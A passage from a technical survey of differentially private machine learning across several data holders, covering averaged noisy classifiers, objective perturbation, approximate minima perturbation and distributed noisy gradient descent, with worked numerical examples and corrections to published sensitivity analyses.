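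### The procedure of 2010

Party j has nⱼ records and finds the weights ŵⱼ that minimise J on them. With m parties, the published classifier is

w = (1/m) Σⱼ ŵⱼ + η

Here η is a random vector from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/(n₁ελ), and n₁ is the number of records in the smallest dataset.

Pathak and colleagues wanted to hide every party's weights, its number of records and the noise. They used additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply one by a known number, without reading them. Their protocol needs an aggregator that is honest-but-curious, and it has three stages:

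1. **Finding the smallest party.** Each party splits its record count into two random-looking pieces that add up to the count. The parties shuffle the pieces in an order they keep from the aggregator, then give one set to the aggregator and keep the other. The aggregator masks both sets and shuffles them again, in an order it keeps from the parties. Secure pairwise comparisons then show which position holds the smallest count, but nobody can tell whose count it is.
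2. **Drawing its noise.** The aggregator encrypts a list with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, and both sides undo their shuffles. Each party draws noise sized for its own dataset and multiplies it by its own entry in the list, without knowing whether that entry is 1 or 0. The products add up to the smallest party's noise, still encrypted, because all the others are zero.
3. **Publishing shares.** One party adds a random mask to the encrypted noise and subtracts the mask from its own weights, so the aggregator can decrypt only masked noise. A secure computation then gives every participant a random-looking share of the noisy total. The participants publish their shares, and anyone can add them up and divide by m to get the classifier.

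The protection depends on nobody knowing whose noise is in the published weights, but the smallest party drew that noise and knows its value. Hospital sizes are often public, so a hospital may know that it is the smallest. A party unsure of its rank can subtract its own noise from the weights and check whether the classifier improves on its own records. Jayaraman and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the noise inside the secure computation.

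### How far one record moves the average

By the sensitivity formula for finished weights, replacing one of party j's nⱼ records moves its local classifier by at most

2G/(nⱼλ)

or 0.4 in the running example. The published classifier is an average of m such weight vectors, and the record affects only one of them. The average therefore moves by at most

2G/(m nⱼ λ)

which is largest for the smallest party. With 100 parties of 500 records it is 0.004, the same as for a classifier trained on all 50,000 records together.

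In their 2010 proof, Pathak and colleagues omitted the division by m. They scaled the noise to the movement of the local classifier instead of the average, so they required m times more noise than the guarantee needs. With 100 parties and a stated ε of 0.5, the true ε is 0.005. They also borrowed a sensitivity bound that assumes a penalty with the factor ½, which their penalty lacks. This makes their noise too large by another factor of two, which the figures below leave out. Jayaraman and colleagues restored the missing 1/m in 2018 and set the noise scale to 2G/(m n₁ λε).

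In a simpler method, each party adds noise to its own weights and sends them openly. The average is differentially private because, as Pentyala, Railsback and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation*, each party's noisy weights are already private, the parties' records do not overlap, and averaging is only later processing. Rane, Pathak and Ramakrishnan (2013), in *Differentially private aggregate classifier for multiple databases*, the patent on the 2010 method, reject the simpler method, arguing that the combined noise no longer has the right distribution and the result is therefore not differentially private. The distribution does change, but the guarantee still holds. Averaging m independent noises also divides their spread by √m, so in the running example this method is ten times less noisy than the 2010 protocol.

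In the running example, the noise scale is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 under the 2010 rule, about 0.8/√100 = 0.08 if each party perturbs its own classifier, and 0.004/0.5 = 0.008 if noise is added once, after secure averaging.

The excess noise in the 2010 method does protect each party's records as a whole. If a hospital replaces all 500 of its records, its old and new weight vectors each have length at most 11.8, so they differ by at most 23.5 and the average moves by at most 0.235. With a noise scale of 0.8, this gives party-level privacy with ε = 0.29. Party-level privacy at ε = 0.5 requires a noise scale of 0.47.

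### Noise for a whole list of weights

The sensitivity above is a Euclidean length, so the parties need Chaudhuri and colleagues' vector noise, whose density falls with Euclidean length, at scale s. If software instead draws Laplace noise separately for each weight at the same scale, the density falls with the sum of the absolute values. When d weights change, the sum of the absolute changes can be √d times the Euclidean length of the change, so with 20 weights the real ε can be as high as 2.2 rather than 0.5. *Accuracy First* (2017) uses separate draws, so it sizes them by the sum of the absolute changes.

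Jayaraman and colleagues checked their noise by sampling it 1,000 times. At scale 0.008, they found a standard deviation of 0.0122, close to the 0.0113 expected from single Laplace draws. In the correct vector noise, each coordinate has standard deviation s√(d+1), where s is the scale and d is the number of weights. This gives 0.037 for 20 weights at the same scale. If their experiments, which used 122 features, drew the noise for each weight from a separate Laplace distribution, the classifiers were less private than stated.

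Pentyala and colleagues give a recipe for the correct noise. Draw d standard normal numbers and divide them by their joint length, which gives a random direction. Then draw d random numbers u between 0 and 1, add up the values of −ln u and multiply the sum by s, which gives the length. The average length is d × s:

| How the parties add noise | Scale | Average length, 20 weights | Average length, 200 weights |
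|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 rule | 0.8 | 16 | 160 |
| Each party perturbs its own classifier | about 0.08 | 1.6 | 16 |
| One draw after secure averaging | 0.008 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

Since the weight vector has length at most 11.8, the noise added under the 2010 rule overwhelms even the small classifier, and local noise overwhelms the larger one. If the parties accept δ = 10⁻⁶ and noise is drawn once, after averaging, Gaussian noise is shorter than this vector noise for classifiers with about 28 or more weights.

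### Small parties and inexact training

The party with the fewest records determines how much noise the average needs. Suppose one of the 100 hospitals is a clinic with 50 records. One of its records can move the clinic's weights by 4 and the average by 0.04, so the noise becomes ten times larger than before. The clinic's classifier also counts as much as any other in the average, even though it is probably the worst of the hundred.

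Weighting the parties by size solves both problems. If party j's weights count in proportion nⱼ/N, where N is the total number of records, one record moves the result by at most

(nⱼ/N) · 2G/(nⱼλ) = 2G/(Nλ)

whatever the size of its party. Each party multiplies its weights by nⱼ before the secure sum, and the group divides the total by N. The parties have to reveal N, but the definition of privacy used here never protected it, because replacing a record leaves every count unchanged.

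All these figures assume that each party finds the exact minimum of J. Kirschte, Meiser and colleagues criticise the 2018 analysis for this assumption in *Distributed DP-Helmet* (2022), because real training stops early and the guarantee does not cover what the training algorithm may leak. One remedy uses the curvature of J. If a party stops only when the length of its gradient is at most r, its weights lie within r/λ of the minimum, and the sensitivity grows by at most 2r/λ. Stopping at r = 0.0001 raises the sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.42.

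A mistaken λ does more damage. The Python library scikit-learn sets the penalty through a parameter C, which equals 1/(nλ) in this notation. Pentyala and colleagues set C = 1 in the averaging method they used for comparison, and describe C as the inverse of λ. For a party with 500 records, C = 1 means λ = 0.002 and a sensitivity of 2. Reading C as the inverse of λ would instead give λ = 1 and a sensitivity of 0.004, and noise scaled to that sensitivity would be 500 times too small.

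On medical claims data at ε = 1, averaging locally perturbed classifiers gave an accuracy of 85.79% with two data owners, 83.36% with four and 76.92% with eight. Training on all the records inside a secure computation gave 87.98% regardless of the number of owners. If the noise in the averaged classifiers was too small, the real gap between the two methods is wider.

### The error that remains without noise

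Even with no noise at all, the average of the local classifiers is not the classifier that the pooled records would give. Pathak and colleagues bounded the distance between the average ŵ and the pooled optimum w* by

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ (m − 1)/(n₁λ)

This is 19.8 in the running example, which says little about weights that are at most 11.8 long.

The bound also cannot hold for all data. If every party enters each of its records twice, the classifiers stay the same, but n₁ doubles and the bound halves. Adding more copies would push the bound towards zero without changing the true distance. A lemma by Chaudhuri and colleagues supports only a weaker bound. If two functions both have curvature of at least λ and their gradients never differ by more than g, their minima are at most g/λ apart. For parties of equal size, the gradient of one party's J can differ from that of the pooled J by up to 2(1 − 1/m),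 so the distance is at most 2(1 − 1/m)/λ. This bound does not depend on the number of records, so when hospitals treat different kinds of patients, larger datasets need not bring the average closer to the pooled optimum. Jayaraman and colleagues derived their accuracy guarantee from the 2010 bound, and it has the same flaw.

When all parties draw their records from the same population, the error shrinks as the local datasets grow. *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information* (Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Each record has a measurement z, equally likely to be 1 or 2, and an outcome z³. The model predicts θz, and training minimises the squared error. With unlimited data, the best θ is 3.4. A party with a single record fits it perfectly by choosing θ = z², which is either 1 or 4, so the average over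 many such parties approaches 2.5 rather than 3.4. With n records per party, the shared error is about 0.58/n, or 0.001 for n = 500.

Averaging thus cancels the errors that differ from party to party but keeps the error they have in common, which statisticians call bias. Tepavčević and colleagues cite a bound on the mean squared error of averaged estimates which, without constants, is

1/(mn) + 1/n²

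The first term is what pooled training would achieve, and the second comes from the bias. For 100 parties with 500 records each, the terms are 0.00002 and 0.000004. For 1,000 parties with 50 records each, the first term stays the same and the second rises to 0.0004, twenty times the first. As a rule of thumb, averaging works when there are fewer parties than records per party.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, show the same effect without any privacy noise. They divided 32,768 images among the parties and gave the server 8,192 of its own. As the number of parties rose from 2 to 512, the accuracy of the averaged classifier fell from 85.59% to 80.66%. With 512 parties, the server did about three percentage points better using only its own images.

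Bias can be much larger when training pushes many weights to exactly zero, a common way of handling more measurements than the data can support. In *Aggregating Private Sparse Learning Models Using Multi-Party Computation* (2016), Tian, Jayaraman and colleagues tested such a classifier on artificial data with 200 records per party. The plain average misclassified 24% of cases with both 20 and 100 parties, compared with about 17% for pooled training. When each party estimated its own bias and subtracted it before averaging, the error fell to 18%.

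On the records of 920 heart patients from four hospitals, the error rates were 32.9% for the plain average, 22.0% for the corrected average and 20.8% for pooled training. Tian and colleagues added no privacy noise. Adding it after the correction would require a new sensitivity bound, because 2G/(nλ) applies only to the uncorrected weights.

### The census experiment

Pathak and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census. The task is to use 123 yes-or-no features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided 32,561 training records among five parties in three ways, so that the smallest party held 20%, 15% or 10% of the records, and used another 16,281 records for testing. They set λ = 1 and averaged the results over 200 runs.

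The even split consistently had the lowest error of the three. Error fell for all three splits as ε rose towards 0.4, and it fell fastest for the even split, towards the error of an ordinary classifier trained on all the records. A private classifier trained on the pooled records did much better than the averaged classifiers, matching the ordinary one except at very small ε. The unnecessary factor of m probably explains most of this gap, since with five equal parties the averaged classifier had five times as much noise as the pooled one.

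The experiment reveals little about bias. With records scaled to length 1, as the theory requires, a penalty of λ = 1 keeps the weights shorter than 0.5. Each record is then multiplied by roughly one half in its party's weights, so those weights are close to a plain average of the party's records, and such averages combine with almost no loss. A weaker penalty would have been a harder test, as would parties with different populations, which the paper left to future work.

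### Classifiers that cannot be averaged

Averaging requires each parameter to have the same meaning at every party. Logistic regression meets this requirement because the third weight, for example, always applies to the third measurement. Decision trees may not, because each tree is a series of questions about the patient, and two hospitals' trees may contain different questions in a different order. If one tree starts with whether the patient is over 60 and the other with whether blood pressure is above 140, those two questions can't be averaged.

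A neuron's position in a neural network has no fixed meaning. *Federated Learning on Stochastic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which averages the weights between neurons according to their position. Suppose that in one hospital's network the first neuron responds to age and raises the predicted risk, while the second responds to kidney function and lowers it by the same amount. Another hospital's network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so the two networks make identical predictions. In the averaged network, both neurons respond to a blend of age and kidney function, and each neuron's effect on the prediction is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore gives every patient the same score.

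Starting all parties from the same initial weights reduces this problem, and Tepavčević and colleagues did so for the small networks in their tests. But the privacy proof still fails for neural networks, because their loss has many minima. Changing one record can lead training to a distant minimum, so 2G/(nλ) no longer bounds the sensitivity.

*Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) surveys one-shot federated learning, which covers methods that need only one round of communication. Kirschte and colleagues average only one layer. Every party runs its images through the same network, trained beforehand on public data, and trains only a simple classifier on the output. Each party adds Gaussian noise, sized on the assumption that at least half the parties are honest, and a secure sum produces the average. With CIFAR-10 divided among 1,000 parties, this method reached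 86% accuracy at ε = 0.4.

For support vector machines, a close relative of logistic regression, Kirschte and colleagues also prove that the average converges to the pooled classifier. When each party held images of only one class, accuracy fell by two percentage points. But they acknowledge that for any method with a single round of messages, there are learning problems on which the excess risk grows exponentially with the number of weights.

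For some models, the parties can add up summaries of their records instead of averaging weights. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) does this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, whose solution depends on the records only through two sums: the products of every pair of measurements, and the products of each measurement with the outcome. Each party computes these sums on its own records, and the aggregator adds them up and solves one system of equations. The result is exactly what training on the pooled records would give, even if the parties' populations differ. With 20 measurements per record, each party sends 230 numbers. The method does not carry over to logistic regression, which has no such short summary.

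In other methods, the parties send models that generate artificial examples. *FederatedFactory* (2026) reports that when each party holds only one class, standard methods that average parameters over many rounds do little better than guessing, while its generative method matches training on pooled data. The parties can also combine only their classifiers' predictions, as in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (2016). This works for any mixture of classifiers, including decision trees, but requires unlabelled examples for the classifiers to label.

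## Perturbing the objective before training

Output perturbation scales its noise to the sensitivity 2G/(nλ), which accounts only for the curvature that the penalty gives J. The training records usually add more curvature, so the minimizing weights move less when J changes. In objective perturbation, Chaudhuri and colleagues add a random term to J before training and release the weights that exactly minimize the altered function. The records' curvature therefore reduces the noise's effect on the released weights.

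### The algorithm

Whoever holds the n records proceeds as follows:

1. Let c be a bound on the second derivative of the loss, which is 1/4 for logistic regression. Compute the corrected budget ε′ = ε − log(1 + 2c/(nλ) + c²/(nλ)²).
2. If ε′ is positive, set κ = 0. Otherwise set κ = c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) − λ and reset ε′ to ε/2.
3. Draw a random vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2). Its average length is 2d/ε′.
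4. Find the w that minimises J(w) + bᵀw/n + (κ/2)‖w‖², and release it.

The term bᵀw/n adds the same vector, b/n, to the gradient of J at every w. κ is an extra penalty used when the dataset is so small that the correction would use up the whole privacy budget.

In the running example, one hospital has nλ = 5. The correction is 2 log(1.05) = 0.098, which leaves ε′ = 0.402. With 20 weights, the tilt b/n has an average length of 0.20. For all 50,000 records, nλ is 500, the correction is 0.001, and the tilt has an average length of 0.0016.

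### Why the released weights are private

At the minimum of the tilted function the gradient is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

b = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ wᵀxᵢ)) − n(λ + κ)w

For a given dataset, every w therefore corresponds to exactly one b, and every b leads to exactly one w because the tilted function has a single minimum. So the density of releasing w is the density of the corresponding b, multiplied by a factor for how much the mapping from b to w stretches or compresses space.

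Replacing one record changes both parts. The b that leads to a given w moves by the difference between two records' gradients, which is at most 2, so its density changes by a factor of at most e^(ε′). The stretching factor depends on the curvature of the objective, and Chaudhuri and colleagues show that it changes by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))². The logarithm of this bound is the correction in step 1, so the two changes multiply to at most e^ε. When step 2 adds a penalty, it sets κ so that the stretching factor changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2).

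The published formula squares 1 + c/(nλ), which is more than is necessary for the proof. Removing a record can only lower the curvature, and adding one multiplies the stretching factor by at most 1 + c/(nλ). Half the correction would therefore be enough, or 0.049 instead of 0.098 for one hospital. The figures below use the published formula.

### What the proof requires

The loss must be convex and twice differentiable, with a first derivative of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most c. Each record must have a norm of at most 1. The penalty must be smooth and curve upwards everywhere, which rules out penalties that set many weights to exactly zero. Step 4 must find the exact minimum.

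Support vector machines don't meet the smoothness condition because their loss has a corner. Chaudhuri and colleagues round off the corner, but c increases as the remaining bend gets sharper. With the smoothing they used, c = 1, and the correction for a party with 500 records uses 0.365 of the budget of 0.5.

In *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024) point out that the proof also requires the loss to depend on the weights only through the single number wᵀx, a condition that had gone unnoticed for about a decade. Otherwise, one record can change the curvature in many directions at once, and the correction grows in proportion to the number of weights. Logistic regression and support vector machines satisfy this condition, but later papers had stated the guarantee for convex losses in general.

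### How much it gains over output perturbation

If the records contribute curvature h in some direction, objective perturbation shifts the weights in that direction by λ/(λ + h) times as much as output perturbation, whose shift doesn't depend on h. This ignores the budget correction. For logistic regression, h can reach 1/4, so with λ = 0.01 the shift can be up to 26 times smaller. But the curvatures in all directions add up to at most 1/4. If they are spread evenly over 20 weights, each is at most 0.0125, and the shift is at most about 2.3 times smaller.

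Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the two methods at ε = 0.1 on the Adult census data and on KDDCup99, a collection of network connections in which the task is to spot denial-of-service attacks. These are the lowest error rates they found for any λ:

| Data and classifier | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
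| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

A classifier that gives every person in Adult the same answer is wrong about 25% of the time, so output perturbation learned almost nothing from that dataset. The private error rates are also somewhat optimistic, because they don't account for the privacy lost in choosing λ. Adult was too small for the paper's private tuning procedure, which trains with each λ on a separate part of the data and then makes a randomised choice that favours low error.

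The gap between the methods depends on λ as the curvature argument predicts. For logistic regression on Adult at λ = 0.003, output perturbation had an error of 31.6%, compared with 21.6% for objective perturbation. At λ = 0.03, where the penalty supplies most of the curvature, the errors were nearly equal, at 24.6% and 24.8%. Objective perturbation had the same error of 82.5% at the three smallest values of λ because step 2 replaced all three with the same larger penalty. Pure noise should give an error near 50%, so something else probably went wrong in those runs.

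### Gaussian noise

Kifer, Smith and Thakurta (2012), in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, modified the method to use less noise and extended it to hard constraints on the weights and to non-differentiable penalties. The extension relies on their proof that if a sequence of differentially private algorithms converges, its limit is also differentially private. The guarantee therefore still holds when a sequence of smooth penalties converges to a non-differentiable one.

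Their version draws b from a Gaussian distribution and accepts a δ above zero. As Redberg and colleagues restate the theorem, each coordinate of b needs a standard deviation of

σ = G √(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε

and nλ must be at least 2c/ε. Here neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is 21.7, and nλ must be at least 1, so even a single hospital qualifies.

Redberg and colleagues then tightened the analysis by calculating the privacy loss numerically, directly from the Gaussian distribution. Their formula lowers σ to about 8.4 for the 50,000 pooled records. They also proved that no analysis can bring σ below that of the ordinary Gaussian mechanism, which is about 8.1 here, so a tighter analysis could lower it only slightly further.

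Under replacement of one record, Gaussian noise with σ = 17 per coordinate is enough, regardless of the number of weights. The original noise has a standard deviation of 18 per coordinate with 20 weights and 57 with 200, so Gaussian noise helps most with large classifiers.

### Each party perturbs its own problem

The simplest way to use objective perturbation with many parties is for each party to run the whole algorithm on its own records and send the resulting weights for averaging. This needs no encryption, and neither does having each party add noise to its finished weights. Jayaraman and colleagues compare their methods with averages of locally private classifiers.

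The price is that every party pays the correction and draws the noise for its own small dataset. The table divides the same 50,000 records among different numbers of parties, with 20 weights and ε = 0.5:

| Records per party | Correction | ε′ | Total penalty λ + κ | Average length of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.010 | 0.0016 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
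| 500 | 0.098 | 0.402 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.446 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 3.2 |

The gradient of the average loss has length at most 1, so parties with 100 records or fewer train mostly on noise. Parties with 100 records do worse than those with 50 because of a flaw in step 2, which adds a penalty only when ε′ would otherwise be zero or negative, as it would with 88 records or fewer. A party with 89 records gets no penalty and is left with an ε′ of only 0.005. The proof also allows the penalty whenever ε′ falls below ε/2, so parties with 89 to 187 records should use it too.

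With 500 records per party, the tilt moves one hospital's weights by up to 20 on average, and averaging over 100 hospitals reduces this to about 2. A single noise draw added after secure averaging of ordinary classifiers moved the averaged weights by 0.16. With objective perturbation, a single draw after averaging is not possible, because the noise has to enter the objective before each party trains.

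Averaging also leaves a bias that grows as the local datasets shrink. Suppose the model has one weight, and every record has x = 1 and y = +1. Training without noise gives a weight of 3.36. If two parties draw noise of average size but opposite sign, then with 500 records each they get weights of 3.14 and 3.62, which average to 3.38. With 50 records each, they get 1.33 and 4.54, which average to 2.93.

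The second case has two sources of error. The extra penalty alone would lower the weight to 2.34. The noise raises the average weight, because the logistic loss flattens out at large weights, so noise that pushes the weight away from zero moves it further than equal noise pushing it towards zero. Adding more parties of the same size removes neither error.

### One perturbed problem for all parties

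The parties can avoid these losses by minimising a single tilted objective over all 50,000 records. Each party j can add its own term bⱼᵀw to its part of the sum. The total tilt is then the sum of the bⱼ, so the parties can split Gaussian noise into shares as they would for any other sum.

Finding the minimum is harder. If the parties run the whole minimisation inside a secure computation, they reveal only the final weights and the privacy guarantee holds, but they have to compute every gradient under encryption, which is very slow.

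It is tempting to exchange gradients openly instead, on the grounds that each one contains noise. But the noise is the same vector every time. Anyone who subtracts a party's gradient at one set of weights from its gradient at another removes the tilt completely. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the same subtraction works on the totals. An observer who knows every record but one can also subtract the known records' contributions, and what remains is

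yx · [1/(1 + exp(y w₁ᵀx)) − 1/(1 + exp(y w₂ᵀx))]

where w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights. This is a multiple of the last patient's record with no noise in it. Objective perturbation therefore protects the final minimum and nothing that the parties reveal on the way to it.

The same problem affects the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split one minimisation among several parties. Each party j keeps its own copy wⱼ of the weights. In every round it minimises

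Jⱼ(wⱼ) + uⱼᵀ(wⱼ − z) + (ρ/2)‖wⱼ − z‖²

where Jⱼ is its own objective, z is the current consensus and ρ sets how strongly the copies pull together. The parties exchange their copies, compute a new consensus and adjust each uⱼ according to how far wⱼ still lies from it. No gradient changes hands. But at the minimum, the gradient of Jⱼ must equal −uⱼ − ρ(wⱼ − z), and an observer who has followed the messages knows every term on the right. Each exchanged copy thus gives away an exact gradient, or one with the same removable tilt.

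Private versions of ADMM therefore need fresh noise in every round, and each round uses part of the privacy budget. Basic composition over 100 rounds allows ε = 0.005 per round. At that level, one hospital's tilt has an average length of at least 16, and the correction fits into the round's budget only if λ + ρ is above 0.2. Such methods depend on tighter privacy accounting or on making more progress in each round. *Differentially Private ADMM for Convex Distributed Learning* (2020) aims to improve accuracy with a multi-step approximation. It is easy to forget to count the privacy loss from every round, and Jayaraman and colleagues find this mistake in an earlier gradient method by Rajkumar and Agarwal.

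### When training stops short of the minimum

Early stopping also undermines the privacy guarantee of objective perturbation, even when all the records are in one place, because the point where the software stops depends on the records in ways the proof does not cover.

Approximate minima perturbation, which Roger Iyengar and colleagues published in 2019, allows training to stop short of the exact minimum by adding noise a second time. The algorithm minimises the tilted objective until the gradient's norm is at most a threshold τ, then adds Gaussian noise to the weights before releasing them. By the same curvature argument as for output perturbation, the gap between the stopping point and the exact minimum changes by at most 2τ/λ when a record changes, so the second noise only has to mask a change of that size.

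The original privacy proof was wrong about how the gap depends on the first noise. Redberg and colleagues corrected it for linear models by treating the result as two releases, the exact minimum and then the gap, and adding their privacy losses. They also showed that records' gradients can be clipped during training, since for linear models this amounts to minimising a different convex loss. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) uses a similar construction and allocates half of ε and half of δ to the exact minimum.

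The second noise can be negligible. *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation* (Collet, Dadashi and colleagues, 2018) sets τ = 1/n² and gives the last step 1% of the budget. For the 50,000 pooled records, these settings add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0001 to each weight.

Collet and colleagues applied the method across companies. Bluecore, a marketing firm, held separate customer data for 38 retailers and wanted to predict who would buy something in the next 15 days. It trained a private classifier for each retailer at ε = 0.01. To help a new retailer with one month of data, it applied all the private classifiers to that retailer's customers and trained a set of decision trees on the predictions.

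This raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks buyers above non-buyers, by an average of 4.85% over ordinary logistic regression on the new retailer's own data. The gain was 9.72% when the private classifiers were trained using stochastic gradient descent with output perturbation, but that method had an advantage because Bluecore tuned it on the new retailer's data, whereas it set approximate minima perturbation by fixed rules.

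The gains are weak evidence that the retailers learned from one another. Most of the classifiers from approximate minima perturbation were close to random on their own. But each customer had only 19 features, and 38 random scores computed from 19 features preserve nearly all the information in them. The decision trees could therefore have beaten logistic regression by learning from the new retailer's own customers alone. Training the same trees directly on the 19 features would have tested this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

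### Comparison with noisy gradient descent

For linear models, the main alternative to objective perturbation is gradient descent with noise added at every step. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which is more accurate. Redberg and colleagues count the experiments in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) among those that favour noisy gradient descent, and those of Iyengar and colleagues among those that favour objective perturbation.

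Much depends on who pays for tuning. Noisy gradient descent needs a good learning rate, and every rate that someone tries on the private records costs privacy. With approximate minima perturbation, the guarantee is the same for any solver that reaches the threshold, so one can try any number of learning rates for free once b is fixed. Redberg and colleagues measured accuracy at δ = 10⁻⁵, with and without charging noisy gradient descent for choosing its learning rate:

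| Data | ε | Noisy gradient descent, tuning not charged | Approximate minima perturbation | Noisy gradient descent, tuning charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

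Objective perturbation does clearly better when the privacy budget is small and has to cover tuning. However, the tuning in that comparison searched learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, and someone with public data or experience of similar problems could start from a much narrower range. For them, the column that leaves tuning out of the budget is the better guide, and noisy gradient descent is slightly ahead throughout that column. The table also did not use the tightest privacy accounting available for noisy gradient descent.

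Objective perturbation also needs less computation than noisy gradient descent. To reach the best possible accuracy guarantee with n records, the number of gradient evaluations it needs is proportional to n log n, compared with n² for noisy gradient descent. For 50,000 records, ignoring constant factors, that is about 540,000 evaluations compared with 2.5 billion. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) studies a combination of the two approaches.

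These comparisons all assume that one organisation holds the records. Noisy gradient descent has an advantage when many parties hold them. It adds fresh noise at every step, so the parties can reveal each noisy gradient and need secure computation only to add up their contributions.

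## Distributed gradient descent with noisy gradients

In noisy gradient descent, all parties train one shared set of weights from the start. In every round they combine their gradients, with fresh noise added, so training moves toward the classifier they would get by pooling their records, however the records are divided among them.

### One round

Let N be the total number of records, C the clipping bound and η the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. A round then runs as follows:

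1. The aggregator sends the current weights w to every party.
2. Each party picks each of its records independently with probability q.
3. For each picked record, the party computes the gradient g of the loss and clips it to g/max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Each party adds up its clipped gradients. A secure computation adds the parties' sums together, adds Gaussian noise and reveals only the noisy total.
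5. The aggregator divides the total by qN, the expected number of picked records, adds the gradient of the penalty, λw, and subtracts η times the result from w.

The penalty needs no noise, because it depends only on weights that everyone already knows. It should also be left out when gradients are clipped. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that including the penalty raises the bound on a record's gradient from 1 to 1 + λR, where R is the maximum allowed length of w. In the running example the higher bound is 1.12, so a program that includes the penalty and still clips at 1 distorts some gradients without gaining any privacy.

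The parties can also supply the noise in shares, as they do in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021).

### A round by hand

Suppose two hospitals train a classifier with two weights, both currently zero. The clipping bound is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no penalty, and each hospital has picked two records.

| Hospital | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
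|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| B | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| B | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

Hospital A's sum is (0.9, 0.4) and hospital B's is (−0.6, −1), so the total is (0.3, −0.6). Suppose the noise is (0.5, −0.2). The revealed total is then (0.8, −0.8), its average over four records is (0.2, −0.2), and the new weights are (−0.1, 0.1).

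Without clipping, the total would have been (2.7, 1.6), and one unusual patient at hospital A would have made the second weight move the other way. Clipping removes that influence, which helps privacy but can move the weights in the wrong direction.

The noise in this example is far too small. Releasing the total once at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 21 in each coordinate, while the total of four clipped gradients has length at most 4.

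### From a trusted third party to a secure sum

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2012) proposed the first method of this kind for several parties in *A Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multiparty Classification*. They objected that the accuracy of averaged local classifiers depends on how many parties there are and how unevenly they share the data. Their algorithm minimises the joint objective directly, and its accuracy guarantees depend on neither. In exchange, it provides a slightly weaker form of differential privacy than the method of Pathak and colleagues.

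A third party runs the gradient descent. In each iteration, the parties add noise to what they send, and the third party combines the results. The noise comes from two sources, one Gaussian and one Laplace.

Jayaraman and colleagues raised three objections in 2018. First, the parties must trust the third party. Second, each party knows the noise it drew, so colluding parties can subtract theirs. Third, the Laplace noise in each iteration uses the full ε, although the stated ε is supposed to cover all of training. With ε = 0.5 and the 1,500 iterations they ran, basic composition gives a total of 750. Tighter composition rules still give a total in the hundreds, so the guarantee is worthless. The method came close to the best accuracy in their tests because it added about as much noise as their own method, but for a much weaker guarantee.

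Meanwhile, new methods had appeared for data held by one organisation. Wu and colleagues describe a 2013 method that added enough noise at every step to make each step private. A 2014 method needed less noise because each step used only a random sample of the records. Wu and colleagues found both much less accurate than ordinary training and returned to adding noise once, at the end. For losses with a penalty, they proved that the sensitivity of the final weights is 2G/(nλ) after any number of passes over the data. This holds if the learning rate falls on a set schedule and G also covers the penalty. Training therefore no longer has to find the exact minimum, but the proof still requires a convex loss.

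Neural networks have no such loss, and their gradients have no natural upper bound. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) bounded each record's contribution by clipping its gradient to a norm of at most C. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually only the average over a batch, which does not limit what one record contributes. They also introduced a much tighter way to add up the privacy loss. With one organisation holding all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, they reached accuracies of 90%, 95% and 97% at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, with record-level privacy and δ = 10⁻⁵. The same kind of network reached 98.3% without privacy. They treated datasets as neighbouring if one could be made from the other by adding or removing an image, so the sensitivity of the summed gradients is C. It would be 2C if neighbouring datasets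 differed by replacing an image.

### How far one record moves the joint gradient

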